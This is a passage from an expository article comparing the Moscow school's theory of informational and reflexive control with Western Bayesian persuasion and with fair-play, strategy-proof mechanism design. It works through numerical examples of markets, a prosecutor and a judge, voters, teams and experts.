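Novikov and Chkhartishvili treat stability as an extra requirement, which a principal needs only if it wants the same behaviour month after month.

The principal can sometimes protect a false belief by controlling what the agent sees. The 2014 survey includes this case by letting the principal influence the observed result as well as the agent's beliefs. In a model from the 2004 book, a producer sells through a middleman, and they agree in advance how to split the income. Only the middleman knows the market price. He reports a price, true or not, and the producer decides how much to make. Control is stable if the producer gets the income it expected from the report. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find that the middleman can secure his maximum income whatever the agreed split, and that the producer sometimes earns more than it would have from a true report.

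The producer cares only about what it receives per unit, which is its share multiplied by the reported price. Suppose the market price is 12 and making x units costs the producer x²/2, so it makes w units when it is paid w per unit. The middleman keeps 12 − w on each unit and earns the most, 36, when w = 6. To bring the payment to 6, he reports the true price if the producer's share is a half, a price of 8 if it is three-quarters, and 24 if it is a quarter. In each case the producer makes 6 units and earns 18. If he had reported the true price when the share was a quarter, the producer would have made 3 units and earned 4½. The false report is stable because the middleman pays the producer its full share of the price he reported.

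In some problems, the principal has no influence if the equilibrium must be stable. In the book's model of corruption, officials decide how much to take in bribes, and the penalties depend on the average level of corruption. Each official may be wrong about how his colleagues see the penalties. But if the officials observe the average level, that level is the same in every stable equilibrium. Novikov and Chkhartishvili conclude that nobody can change the level of corruption just by changing what officials believe about each other.

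### Why would the agents believe the principal?

In all these calculations, the agents accept whatever the principal tells them. Requiring stability does little to fix this, because the agents' later observations only have to fit the message, and the agents need not ask why the principal sent it. A firm that knows the ministry wants less output has an obvious reason to distrust a low forecast before it sees any price.

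Novikov regards the agents' trust as the main difference between his school's reflexive control and cheap talk, the Western theory of messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. In cheap talk, the receiver works out what the sender's motives imply about the message, whereas agents in reflexive control accept it "without strategic decoding". Novikov also points to Western models with credulous receivers. Assuming such trust is reasonable when the agents don't know that anyone is steering them, as with a rumour whose source they can't identify, but doubtful when a known principal has an obvious interest and speaks more than once.

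In an example from Chkhartishvili's lecture, the agent's best action x is the average value it expects for θ, which is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 7. Suppose, as an addition to the example, that the principal always wants x to be as large as possible. The table gives the agent's action under three assumptions about how it treats messages.

| True θ | The agent believes any message | The message must fit the result the agent sees | The agent knows the principal's aim and asks why it sent the message |
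|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3⅔ |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3⅔ |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3⅔ |

If the agent believes anything, the principal always says "7". If the message has to fit the result, it must include the true value, so the best message is "1 or 7" when θ is 1, "3 or 7" when θ is 3, and "7" when θ is 7. An agent that knows the principal's aim can decode these messages. It chooses 1 on hearing "1 or 7", because the principal would have said "7" if θ were 7. The principal would then do better to say something else. Whatever code the principal uses, it will always prefer the message that leads to the highest action, so no message gives the agent any information. The agent therefore chooses the average of the three possible values, 3⅔.

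The school's answer is concordant informational control, in which the agents know that the principal is trying to influence them and trust its messages anyway. Chkhartishvili (2011), in *The coordinated information management*, proposed the model and established conditions under which such control exists. The English version, Chkhartishvili (2012), introduced the word "concordant". His slides describe how a distrustful agent thinks. It assumes that the principal wants a certain action from it and that this action is good for the principal, and asks whether it is also good for the agent itself. The interaction has four steps:

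1. The principal tells the agent its rule s(θ), which assigns a message to every state of nature.
2. The principal learns the true θ.
3. The principal sends a message s.
4. The agent chooses an action x(s).

An agent that has received s needs to know only which states lead to that message under the rule. Trust is a problem because the principal could depart from its rule once it has learned θ. If the rule were binding, this would be persuasion with commitment, as in the Western theory of Bayesian persuasion. Without a binding rule, the agent can trust the messages if two conditions hold:

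- Each x(s) is the agent's best action, given the states that lead to s under the rule.
- In every state θ, the principal likes the agent's response to s(θ) at least as much as its response to any other message.

Together, these conditions make the principal's rule and the agent's response a Nash equilibrium. The agent has no reason to doubt that the principal has followed its rule, because the principal would gain nothing by breaking it.

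How much the principal can then tell the agent depends on how far their interests differ. Suppose the principal wants the action to be as close as possible to θ + b, which is b higher than the agent would choose if it knew θ.

| Difference b | Messages the agent can trust | Actions when θ is 1, 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | "1", "3" and "7" | 1, 3 and 7 |
| More than 1, up to 2 | "1" and "3 or 7" | 1, 5 and 5 |
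| More than 2 | None that tells it anything | 3⅔ each time |

With b = 1½ and θ = 1, for instance, the principal wants an action of 2½. If the agent believed the message "3", the principal would send it, because 3 is closer to 2½ than 1 is. The agent therefore can't trust a principal that claims to distinguish all three states. If the principal distinguishes only "1" from "3 or 7", a lie would lead to an action of 5, which is further from 2½ than 1 is, so the principal tells the truth.

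This answer is partial because it preserves trust by ruling out deception. An agent under concordant control may be unsure about θ, but the true value is always among those it considers possible. The market lies fail the conditions. If both firms know that the ministry wants less output whatever demand is, they learn nothing from its forecast. The square and the quadrilateral therefore show what a principal can achieve with agents who don't consider its motives. The four steps also cover only one agent and a message about θ, while reflexive control gives agents false beliefs about each other.

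### Applications and the evidence for them

Most of the school's applied models calculate what would happen if agents held certain beliefs, but the school does not check whether real people hold them. The models use data in three places: reported orders for beef, the market shares of real firms, and records from an online social network.

Chkhartishvili's slides use an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, in which a beef importer's sales staff called supermarket buyers. Some buyers heard the standard offer. Others also heard that supplies would soon fall, and they ordered twice as much. A third group heard, in addition, that few people knew about the coming shortage, and they ordered six times as much as the first group.

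In the model, buyers compete in a market like the one the firms compete in. A buyer who thinks everybody knows about the shortage stocks up for one extra period and so orders twice the usual amount. A buyer who thinks only a fifth of the buyers know expects a fifth as many competitors in that extra period. With many buyers, each one who knows can then sell about five times the usual amount in that period, so this buyer orders about six times the usual amount, including the normal order for the current period.

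This is a neat account of why inside information is worth more than public news, and an example of control through beliefs about others' beliefs. But it doesn't test the theory. The model matches two numbers by assuming that there was one extra period and that a fifth of buyers had the information, and nobody measured either. If each buyer had thought that a tenth had it, the same reasoning would have predicted orders about eleven times the normal size.

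Novikov's survey describes a 2025 paper by M.I. Geraskin of Samara University in which the principal influences beliefs through its actions. Each firm in an oligopoly expects its rivals to change their output by some amount for every extra unit it produces, and this amount is called the conjectural variation. The principal is a coalition of all the firms but one. For one period, the coalition responds to the remaining firm according to a false, "phantom" reaction function, so that the firm will expect such responses in future. With two firms and linear demand, if the coalition wants the firm to expect a variation of S, it must act as if its own variation were −1/S − 2.

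In the two-firm market with a demand of 12, suppose firm 2 correctly expects firm 1 to cut output by half a unit for each extra unit that firm 2 produces. Firm 2 then produces 6, firm 1 produces 3, and firm 1 earns 9. If firm 1 wants firm 2 to expect a cut of only a quarter of a unit, the formula gives a phantom variation of 2. Firm 1 responds for one period with (12 − x₂)/4, and firm 2 comes to expect less room to expand. When firm 1 goes back to its true best response, firm 2 produces 4.8 and firm 1 produces 3.6 and earns about 13. Firm 2's belief is false, but it discovers this only if it varies its output again.

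This scheme partly avoids the problem of credulity, since a firm has better reason to trust its rival's actions than a ministry's statements. However, a firm that suspected the coalition of acting to mislead it would discount this evidence too. The control formula is a theoretical calculation, but elsewhere in the series Geraskin uses market shares to estimate how many steps of reasoning particular firms take. Market shares also reflect costs, so wrong assumptions about costs would make these estimates wrong. The estimates also don't test whether a coalition has ever changed a firm's beliefs in this way.

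Petrov and Chkhartishvili studied a principal who tells each agent in a network individually about their incentives, and compared the resulting equilibrium with the one under common knowledge of all the incentives. The difference matters because each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

Suppose two colleagues each have a bonus rate of 6, and each one's best effort is their own rate plus half of the other's effort. Each then chooses an effort of 12. If the principal openly raises both rates to 8, each chooses 16. If it tells each colleague only about their own raise, each expects the other to stay at 12 and chooses 8 + 6 = 14, so the principal gets more effort for the same rates by being open. In the two-firm market, where one firm's output discourages the other's, secrecy raises output more. A subsidy of 3 per unit to both firms raises each firm's output from 4 to 5 if it is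 open, and to 5½ if each firm knows only about its own. Petrov and Chkhartishvili's theoretical paper gives formulas for such comparisons.

A principal can also use informational control to set the beliefs from which agents start learning. In *Game-Theoretical Models of Team Building* (2005), Novikov modelled a team that has to complete a fixed amount of work at the lowest total cost. The cost is lowest when each member's share of the work is proportional to their efficiency, but members know only their own efficiency and guess the others'. They see each other's shares and adjust their guesses step by step until everyone does what the others expect.

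In one run, three members had efficiencies of 1.8, 2 and 2.2, and each initially believed the other two had efficiencies of 2. They settled on shares of 0.316, 0.339 and 0.345, while the best division was 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. All their beliefs about each other were still wrong, but none of them saw anything unexpected.

For two people, Novikov found all the stable beliefs. If r₁₂ is the first person's guess of r₂ and r₂₁ is the second's guess of r₁, the first expects the second to do r₁₂/(r₁ + r₁₂) of the work, and the second actually does r₂/(r₂ + r₂₁). The beliefs are stable when these shares are equal, which happens exactly when r₁₂r₂₁ = r₁r₂. One person's overestimate can therefore offset the other's underestimate. If both adjust their guesses at the same rate, the ratio of the guesses stays constant, so the starting ratio determines where they end up. A manager who can influence first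 impressions can work out which ones lead to the desired division of labour.

If two people have efficiencies of 2 and 1, and each starts by assuming the other's is 2, their guesses converge to about 1.41 each. The more efficient person then does 59% of the work instead of the optimal two-thirds, and if costs are quadratic, the total cost is only 3% above the minimum. Novikov recommends learning through joint work and as much communication as possible, because moving from a false equilibrium to the true one takes extra information. The paper's results are derivations and numerical runs, with no observations of actual teams.

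**Undecided voters.** In the bipolar choice model from the 2004 book, supporters always vote for a candidate, opponents always vote against, and the undecided copy what they expect the average person to do. The principal can spend a budget on turning some opponents into undecided voters, on making the undecided believe that this has happened, or both. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find that if the budget isn't very large, the principal should spend all of it on one of the two.

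Suppose 40% of voters are supporters, 20% are undecided and 40% are opponents. Each undecided voter backs the candidate with a probability p equal to the candidate's expected share of the vote, so p = 0.4 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.5 and a 50% share. If ten percentage points of the population move from opposition to indecision, the candidate gets 57%. If the undecided only believe this has happened, p rises to 0.57, but they are still 20% of voters, so the candidate gets 51.4%. The real change has five times the effect, so with a small budget, creating the belief is worth paying for only if it costs less than a fifth as much.

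*Informational influence and information control models in social networks* (Gubanov, Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2009) treats the spread of opinions as a Markov chain. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of the opinions around them, weighted by trust. The principal changes some people's initial opinions and then lets the averaging run.

Suppose Anna gives her own opinion a weight of ¾ and Boris's a weight of ¼, while Boris weights both equally. If they keep averaging this way, their opinions converge to ⅔ of Anna's initial opinion plus ⅓ of Boris's. If changing either person's opinion costs the same per unit, the principal should spend its whole budget on Anna. Novikov reports that, in general, a principal with linear costs and a limited budget should spend everything on the most influential person. *Dynamic models of informational control in social networks* (Barabanov,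 Korgin and colleagues, 2010) extended the problem to controls that vary over time. Gubanov and colleagues also considered two principals competing over the same network.

To find the most influential person, the principal must know who trusts whom. According to *A model of informational control in active network structures* (2013), the result of control depends on both the principal's awareness and the agents' influence.

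These network models assume that people are even more credulous than in the reflexive games. People average the opinions around them without asking where those opinions came from, and there are no phantom agents. This simplicity also makes the models easier to compare with data. Novikov (2021), in *Models of Strategic Decision-Making under Informational Control*, combined people's opinions and actions in a single model and derived results on when a principal can control them. His 2026 survey reports that members of the school have estimated a general model of this kind on data from an online social network. Of the applications here, this is the closest to an empirical test of informational control. But it concerns how opinions and actions develop together, and does not test the theory's more distinctive claim that a principal can steer people through their beliefs about what others believe.

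## How does this differ from Bayesian persuasion?

Chkhartishvili published his model of concordant control in 2011. That same year, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, two economists at the University of Chicago, published a model that started a large Western literature on steering people through information. In both models the agent knows that the principal is trying to influence it. In the Chicago model, the principal must also keep to the rule it announced, even when it would rather break it.

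### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call the principal the sender and the agent the receiver. The interaction has four steps:

1. Both start with a common prior, here over the states of nature.
2. The sender publicly chooses a disclosure rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state.
3. Chance determines the state, and the rule produces a message.
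4. The receiver sees the message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses her best action.

In their example the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the results.

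If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. His best investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. In each of these 60 cases guilt is exactly as likely as innocence, so the judge convicts, although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

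The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's beliefs after the investigation have to average back to the prior of 0.3, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. A 60% conviction rate meets this condition if the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 for the convicted defendants and 0 for the rest, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Every conviction needs a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts a share p of defendants, p × 0.5 can be at most 0.3, and p can be at most 0.6.

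Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction, since some rule can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. The sender's problem is therefore

max over τ of E[v(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀,

where μ₀ is the prior, μ is the receiver's belief after the message, τ is the distribution of these beliefs, and v(μ) is the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on μ. The solution is the height at μ₀ of the concave closure of v, the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below v. For the prosecutor, v is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The concave closure is the straight line 2μ up to 0.5, which gives 0.6 at the prior of 0.3.

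The same condition prevents the ministry in the two-firm market from changing average output. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 6 or 12, both firms know this, and the ministry commits to a rule for sending them messages, public or private. Each firm produces half the difference between the demand it expects and the rival output it expects. Averaged over all messages, these expectations equal the true averages, so average outputs satisfy x₁ = (9 − x₂)/2 and x₂ = (9 − x₁)/2. Each firm therefore produces 3 on average, for a total of 6, whatever the rule. Firms that believe a forecast of 6 without question produce 4 in total every time. The prosecutor can gain because the judge's decision jumps from acquittal to conviction at a threshold, while the firms' outputs change in proportion to their beliefs.

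### The same courtroom in the Moscow model

In the Moscow model the judge has no prior. The prosecutor chooses whether she is certain that a defendant is guilty or certain that he is innocent. If she believes whatever the prosecutor tells her, he reports guilt every time and she convicts all 100 defendants.

Whether this equilibrium is stable depends on what the judge sees after the trial. If nothing she sees depends on guilt, it is stable, though false for the 70 innocent defendants. If the truth always comes out, only true reports give a stable equilibrium, so a prosecutor who needs stability gets 30 convictions.

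| Situation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gets no information | 0 | 70 |
| The evidence always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The judge knows the prosecutor's motive, and he can report what he likes | 0 | 70 |
| The judge knows his motive, and he has to follow his announced rule | 60 | 70 |
| The judge believes whatever he reports | 100 | 30 |

If the judge is wary, commitment gains the prosecutor 60 convictions, since she would otherwise ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender facing a rational receiver can't gain more through any other form of communication than in their model, so the prosecutor can get the last 40 convictions only from a judge who is not rational in their sense. Under the binding rule, she is right as often as if she had ignored him, but if she believes everything, she is right in only 30 cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow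 comment that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be involved.

The prior limits the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion and later observation limits him in informational control, but the prior can matter there too if the judge observes many cases. Suppose she takes every report literally but knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and keeps a tally of the reports. After many cases, a prosecutor who reports guilt more than 30% of the time contradicts what she knows. To avoid this, he can get only 30 convictions per 100 defendants, half of what he gets from a judge who understands that his reports of guilt are wrong half the time.

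### What holds the prosecutor to his rule?

If the prosecutor were free to depart from his rule, he would report guilt even when the evidence pointed to innocence. His best rule instead incriminates some innocent defendants at random and clears the others. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), he gains from commitment because his best rule randomises, and each fact implies the other.

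Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where something outside the model enforces the rule. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. The possible outcomes are the same even if the prosecutor can keep his results private, as long as the judge knows which tests he ordered and can verify whatever he shows her. She can then treat a missing result as bad for his case.

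Repetition can also make a rule credible. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes Edward Lazear's model of police patrols. Suppose ten officers can each watch one of 100 miles of road, and a driver gains 1 from speeding over a mile and is fined 5 if caught.

- If the police choose their miles at random, the expected fine is 0.5 a mile and the driver speeds everywhere.
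- If they always watch the same ten miles, the driver obeys only there.
- If they announce a stretch of 50 miles and patrol a random ten of them each day, the expected fine on that stretch is 1, which is just enough to make the driver obey on all 50.

A principal in the Moscow theory would put dummy police cars on all 100 miles. The driver would then obey the speed limit everywhere until he sped past a dummy and received no fine.

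Economists are still studying the commitment assumption, as the title of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) suggests. Commitment can also help the agent. In the earlier example with states 1, 3 and 7, a principal who wanted actions 1½ higher than the agent did could credibly reveal only whether the state was 1. With a binding rule, the principal would do better to reveal all three states, and the agent would learn more.

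### Models between the two

Novikov compares the approaches by how firmly the principal is committed to its rule and how tightly the agents' beliefs are constrained. Bayesian persuasion ranks high on both and reflexive control low. He places his school's newer models, in which true messages rule out possible worlds, closer to Bayesian persuasion than the point-type games are. These placements are his own assessment, and he describes them as accurate only "up to a zone".

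The axes are not independent, because commitment matters only when the agent considers the principal's motives. Commitment gains the prosecutor 60 convictions with the wary judge and none with the credulous one. The map is still useful for arranging the Western models that relax one assumption or the other. To compare them, the calculations below use the courtroom example and apply each model's central idea to the prosecutor.

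Some models let the sender commit only partially. In a model by Min, the sender's commitment holds only with some probability q. In one by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, the sender can alter the report with some probability. Suppose the prosecutor has to follow his rule with probability q and can otherwise report what he likes, and the judge can't tell which has happened. When he is free, he reports guilt. Even if his rule never incriminates the innocent, his reports of guilt then cover 30 guilty defendants and 70 × (1 − q) innocent ones. The judge convicts only if those reports cover at most 30 innocent defendants, so q must be at least 4/7. At 4/7 or above, the prosecutor can adjust his rule so that exactly 30 innocent defendants are incriminated, and he still gets all 60 convictions. Below 4/7 he gets none, so a slight loss of credibility can leave the sender with nothing. This fits Novikov's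 report that the sender's payoff in Min's model never falls as q rises.

**Different priors.** Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, let the sender and receiver start with different beliefs. In their example, a politician can run a public experiment before a bureaucrat decides how much effort to put into a policy. His effort rises with the value he expects for an uncertain quantity θ, but less than proportionally. If the two share a prior, no experiment helps the politician. Suppose effort is the square root of the expected θ, and the bureaucrat thinks θ is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Without an experiment, he expects θ to be 5 and exerts an effort of 2.24. If an experiment reveals θ, his effort is 1 or 3. A politician who shares his prior expects this to average only 2. But if she thinks θ is 80% likely to be 9, she expects an average of 2.6, so she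 can raise the effort she expects without saying anything false.

De Clippel and Zhang replace Bayes' rule with other updating rules, and Novikov reports that the concave closure method still works for a wide class of them. Suppose the judge underweights the fact that most defendants are innocent by using the square root of the true prior odds of guilt, which are 3 to 7. The prosecutor can then incriminate about 65% of the innocent, instead of 43% under Bayes' rule, and gets 76 convictions per 100 defendants.

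**Credulous receivers.** Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani study senders who face some receivers who take messages at face value. If a share c of judges believe any report and the rest know the prosecutor's motive, he wins a share c of cases by always reporting guilt. This beats the best binding rule when c is above 60%. If lying would hurt the prosecutor more than a conviction would benefit him, he tells the truth, and even wary judges can believe him without his committing to a reporting rule.

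Crawford modelled deception of opponents who think only a few steps ahead, including the Allied disinformation before the Normandy landings in 1944. A lie can mislead an opponent who believes messages, but the truth can mislead one who expects a lie and reasons no further. The deceiver therefore has to judge correctly how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. Novikov considers this almost exactly the subject of Lefebvre's reflexive control.

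**Persuasion with models.** Schwartzstein and Sunderam study a sender who offers an interpretation of facts that the receiver already has. The receiver adopts it if it makes those facts more probable than her own interpretation does. Suppose the judge knows that the defendant left town, and thinks that 20% of people would have done so, guilty or not. The prosecutor suggests that every guilty person would have left but only 10% of innocent ones. Since her prior belief in guilt is 30%, this gives the departure a probability of 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. That is higher than 0.2, so she accepts his interpretation. Her belief in guilt rises to 0.3/0.37, or 81%, and she convicts. In general, he can find an interpretation that leads her to convict as long as her own gives the facts a probability below 0.6.

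Novikov sees the requirement to fit the data as the direct counterpart of stability. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver checks the story against facts she already has, while stability concerns what the agent will see later. Their sender also has to beat a rival explanation, while in the Moscow theory a belief only has to avoid contradiction.

### False beliefs about other agents

None of these models covers the rumour in the two-firm market. Information design, as economists call persuasion with several agents, does allow private messages. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris treat each message as a recommended action. A rule for choosing recommendations is feasible if every agent, knowing the rule and its own recommendation, wants to follow that recommendation. These conditions are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, so finding the best rule is a linear programming problem.

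In information design models, agents can be unsure what the others have heard, but they all know the rule that generated the messages. These models exclude a principal who lies to firm 1 about what it told firm 2, so Novikov finds no exact analogue of reflexive control in them.

Bayesian persuasion is the better guide to an institution that repeatedly discloses information to people who understand its motives, such as a school that issues grades or a regulator that publishes ratings. It also gives an upper limit on what information can achieve with a rational receiver who shares the sender's prior. The Moscow theory is better suited to one-off deception, to rumours about what others think, and to working out which participant's observations would expose a lie. Neither theory explains where trust comes from. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver trusts the sender to follow the disclosure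 rule, while the Moscow theory assumes that the agent trusts the message itself.

Novikov lists combining informational control and Bayesian persuasion in a single model as an open problem. He wants to use the model to measure the "price of commitment" and the price of false beliefs, by finding how the principal's best result depends on which awareness structures the principal is allowed to create.

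### Who cites whom

Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper cites nobody from the Moscow school. Novikov searched more widely, covering five journals including *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, and found no citations of the school's books in the core mechanism design literature. The citations he found came from Russian authors and from engineering applications. A 2019 volume in which more than eighty researchers discussed the future of economic design also contains no references to the Moscow theory of active systems.

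Language can't be the whole explanation, since the school published about ten books in English between 2013 and 2021. Novikov attributes the gap mainly to the separation between economics and control theory, though he notes that economists do cite Russian results that appear in journals and use economists' terms. Another possible reason is that economists who recognise point-type games as a special case of Bayesian games see little need for a separate theory.

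The lack of citations shows neglect rather than a negative verdict. Independent reviews of the theory by economists are hard to find, so the most detailed comparison is still Novikov's own. He scores the Western tradition below his school on informational control, partly because, he writes, information design covers only full commitment and consistent beliefs. But his own survey describes models by Min, by Lipnowski and colleagues, and by Alonso and Câmara that relax one or the other. His stronger argument is that these models have no equivalent of a principal who creates false beliefs about others' beliefs.

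The Moscow school has systematically compared its results with Western ones since the 1990s, but Novikov found no publications by the school on Bayesian persuasion from 2020 to 2026.

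## What did the same school do about subordinates who misreport to the principal?

In informational control, the principal may mislead the agents. The Moscow school's older theory, Burkov's theory of active systems, began with the opposite problem. The principal draws up plans from figures its subordinates supply, and they supply whatever figures will get them the plans they prefer.

In the basic model, each agent knows something about itself that the principal doesn't, such as its capacity or costs. Call this r. The interaction has four steps:

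1. The principal announces a planning mechanism, a rule that turns reports into plans.
2. Each agent reports a figure s, which may differ from its true r.
3. The rule gives each agent a plan.
4. Each agent decides what to do, given its plan.

The principal knows which values r could take but usually has no probabilities for them, so it judges a rule by its worst case. A mechanism is manipulable if an agent can sometimes do better by reporting falsely than truthfully.

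### A plant that hides its capacity

Suppose a ministry values each unit of a good at 12, and a plant can make x units at a cost of x²/(2r). The plant knows whether its r is 1 or 2, but the ministry doesn't. If it did, it would order 12 units from a weak plant (r = 1) and pay its cost of 72, or order 24 units from a strong plant (r = 2) and pay its cost of 144.

If the ministry asks for r and promises these terms, a strong plant will claim to be weak, because it then gets 72 for 12 units that cost it 36. The ministry can prevent this by paying 180 for 24 units. A strong plant then earns 36 whether it lies or not, and a tiny bonus makes telling the truth strictly better. A weak plant still prefers the small order, because 24 units would cost it 288. The ministry now doesn't need to ask for r, because it can offer both contracts and let the plant choose.

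Economists call the extra 36 an information rent, the payment needed to get a truthful report. The ministry could reduce it by ordering only 8 units from a weak plant, for 32, because a strong plant would then gain only 16 by pretending to be weak. If the ministry thinks both types are equally likely, it should do this, since its average gain rises from 90 to 96. But its gain from a weak plant falls from 72 to 64, so a ministry that follows the Moscow school's usual criterion, the best guaranteed result, keeps the order at 12.

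### The fair play principle

Burkov's idea was to give each agent the plan it would choose for itself if its report were true. English versions of the school's work call this "fair play", "open control" or, in Burkov and Kondrat'yev (1977), *Two-level active systems. III. Equilibria in above-board control laws*, "above-board control". The exact condition is

πᵢ(s) ∈ Arg max φᵢ(z, sᵢ), over all z in Xᵢ(s₋ᵢ)

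- πᵢ(s) is the plan that agent i gets when the agents' reports are s.
- φᵢ(z, sᵢ) is how much an agent whose true parameter was sᵢ would like the plan z.
- Xᵢ(s₋ᵢ) is the menu of plans open to agent i. It may depend on the other agents' reports but not on agent i's own.

Burkov and Anver Enaleev proved in 1985 that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent if and only if such menus exist. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others report. Western economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent.

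The proof is short. If the menus exist, a false report gets the agent the plan on the same menu that is best for someone else, which can't be better for the agent than the plan a true report would get. Conversely, if telling the truth is always best, the menu can be defined as all the plans the agent could get by varying its report, and the true report must then get the best of them.

The Western counterpart is the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson formulated in the 1970s. If each agent has a dominant strategy in a mechanism, the designer can instead ask for the truth and apply to each true report the distortion that the agent would have chosen. The outcome is the same and nobody has a reason to lie, so the designer loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms.

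Burkov, Enaleev and Korgin (2021), in *Incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness of mechanisms of organizational behavior control*, trace how work on misreporting led to both principles. According to Novikov, the condition on menus matches what Western theorists call the taxation principle. Another part of the 1985 theorem, that some fair play mechanism achieves the best guaranteed result for a given incentive scheme, is closer to the revelation principle.

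The school's textbooks prove that claim only for a single agent and for particular classes of mechanism with several agents. In general, an agent's best report may depend on the other agents' parameters, so the designer can't apply the distortion to each report separately. Fair play mechanisms may then be suboptimal, and the textbooks call the general relation an open question.

The condition can also fail slightly when an agent's report affects its own menu. Suppose a principal needs 12 units from two divisions, each of which has a true r of 1 and costs of x²/(2r) for making x units. The principal divides the work in proportion to the reported r and pays the price per unit at which each division would choose to make its share if its report were true. With honest reports, the price is 6, and each division makes 6 units and earns 18. If one division reports ½, its share falls to 4 units, but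 the price rises to 8 and it earns 24. With 100 such divisions and a total of 600 units, the most profitable lie, reporting 0.99, adds only about 0.002 to a profit of 18.

The school's "weak influence hypothesis" is that agents ignore this small effect. Burkov and Kondrat'yev relied on it in 1977, but by 2021 Burkov and colleagues considered models that need it "rather degenerate".

### Three experts and an average

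In the school's model of "active expertise", the principal asks experts for their opinions, and each expert wants the decision to be as close as possible to their own view. Suppose three experts hold views of 2, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the principal averages their reports. Honest reports would lead to a decision of 5⅔.

The expert who holds 2 finds this too high and reports 0. The one who holds 9 finds it too low and reports 10. The expert who holds 6 then gets what he wants by reporting 8, since (0 + 8 + 10)/3 = 6. No expert can do better by changing only his own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A principal that believed the reports would be wrong about all three experts' views, and would think those views averaged 6 when they average about 5.67.

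Taking the median of the three reports and the fixed points 10/3 and 20/3 is a truthful rule with the same result. With true reports, the five numbers in order are 2, 10/3, 6, 20/3 and 9, so the median is 6. The table shows the decisions each expert could bring about by changing their report while the other two tell the truth.

| Expert's view | Report under averaging | Decisions within reach under the median rule | Best of these for the expert |
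|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 to 6⅔ | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 3⅓ to 6⅔ | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 3⅓ to 6 | 6 |

These ranges are the menus of the fair play principle. An expert's true report selects the decision in the range closest to their view, so lying can't help. Averaging also gives each expert a range, but a true report may not select the closest decision in it. When the others report 8 and 10, an expert whose view is 2 can get any decision from 6 to 9⅓. Reporting 2 gives 6⅔, but reporting 0 gives 6, which is closer to their view.

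The fixed points come from the averaging game. When one expert reports 0 and another 10, the third can move the average between 10/3 and 20/3. If the middle view is in that range, the decision equals that view. If it is below or above the range, its holder reports 0 or 10, and the decision is the nearer fixed point, 10/3 or 20/3. With views of 1, 2 and 9, for instance, the reports are 0, 0 and 10, and both rules give 3⅓.

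Hervé Moulin, a Western economist, had already described such median rules, as Novikov acknowledges. Moulin called their fixed numbers "phantom voters", which are unrelated to the phantom agents of reflexive games. Novikov and his colleagues reached the same rules by starting from a manipulable mechanism and looking for a truthful one with the same outcomes.

The median rule gives the principal true information and saves the experts from guessing what the others will report, but it doesn't bring the decision any closer to the honest average of 5⅔. The gap is small in this example and reaches its maximum, about 2.2, when the experts' views are 0, 6⅔ and 6⅔.

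The same method works for a scarce resource. Suppose three departments want 2, 6 and 8 tonnes of steel, but only 12 are available. The principal divides the steel in proportion to their requests, which are limited to 12 tonnes each. The departments request 4.8, 12 and 12, and receive 2, 5 and 5. The equivalent truthful rule gives each department what it asks for, up to a common cap set so that the whole supply is used. Here the cap is 5. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that this is the only strategy-proof rule that wastes nothing and ignores who makes each request.

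The school tested mechanisms for dividing resources in business games and found that no rule that used payments was more efficient than the simple cap. In one series of 19 games with a payment rule, participants came close to the efficient division in only 8, and did so by cooperating. The step-by-step adjustment the theory had predicted never occurred. These results favour simple rules, though they come from the school's own experiments.

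### What the remedy needs

Truthful reports depend on the principal keeping to its rule. Once the experts have reported 2, 6 and 9, the principal knows that their average view is 5⅔, and it may prefer that decision to 6. If the experts expect it to switch, they will go back to reporting 0, 8 and 10. So the principal can get the true figures only if it doesn't use them in any other way that matters to the experts. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole studied the same kind of problem in production planning, where a principal that cannot commit to its rule raises the target for a plant that has done well, so plants hold back.

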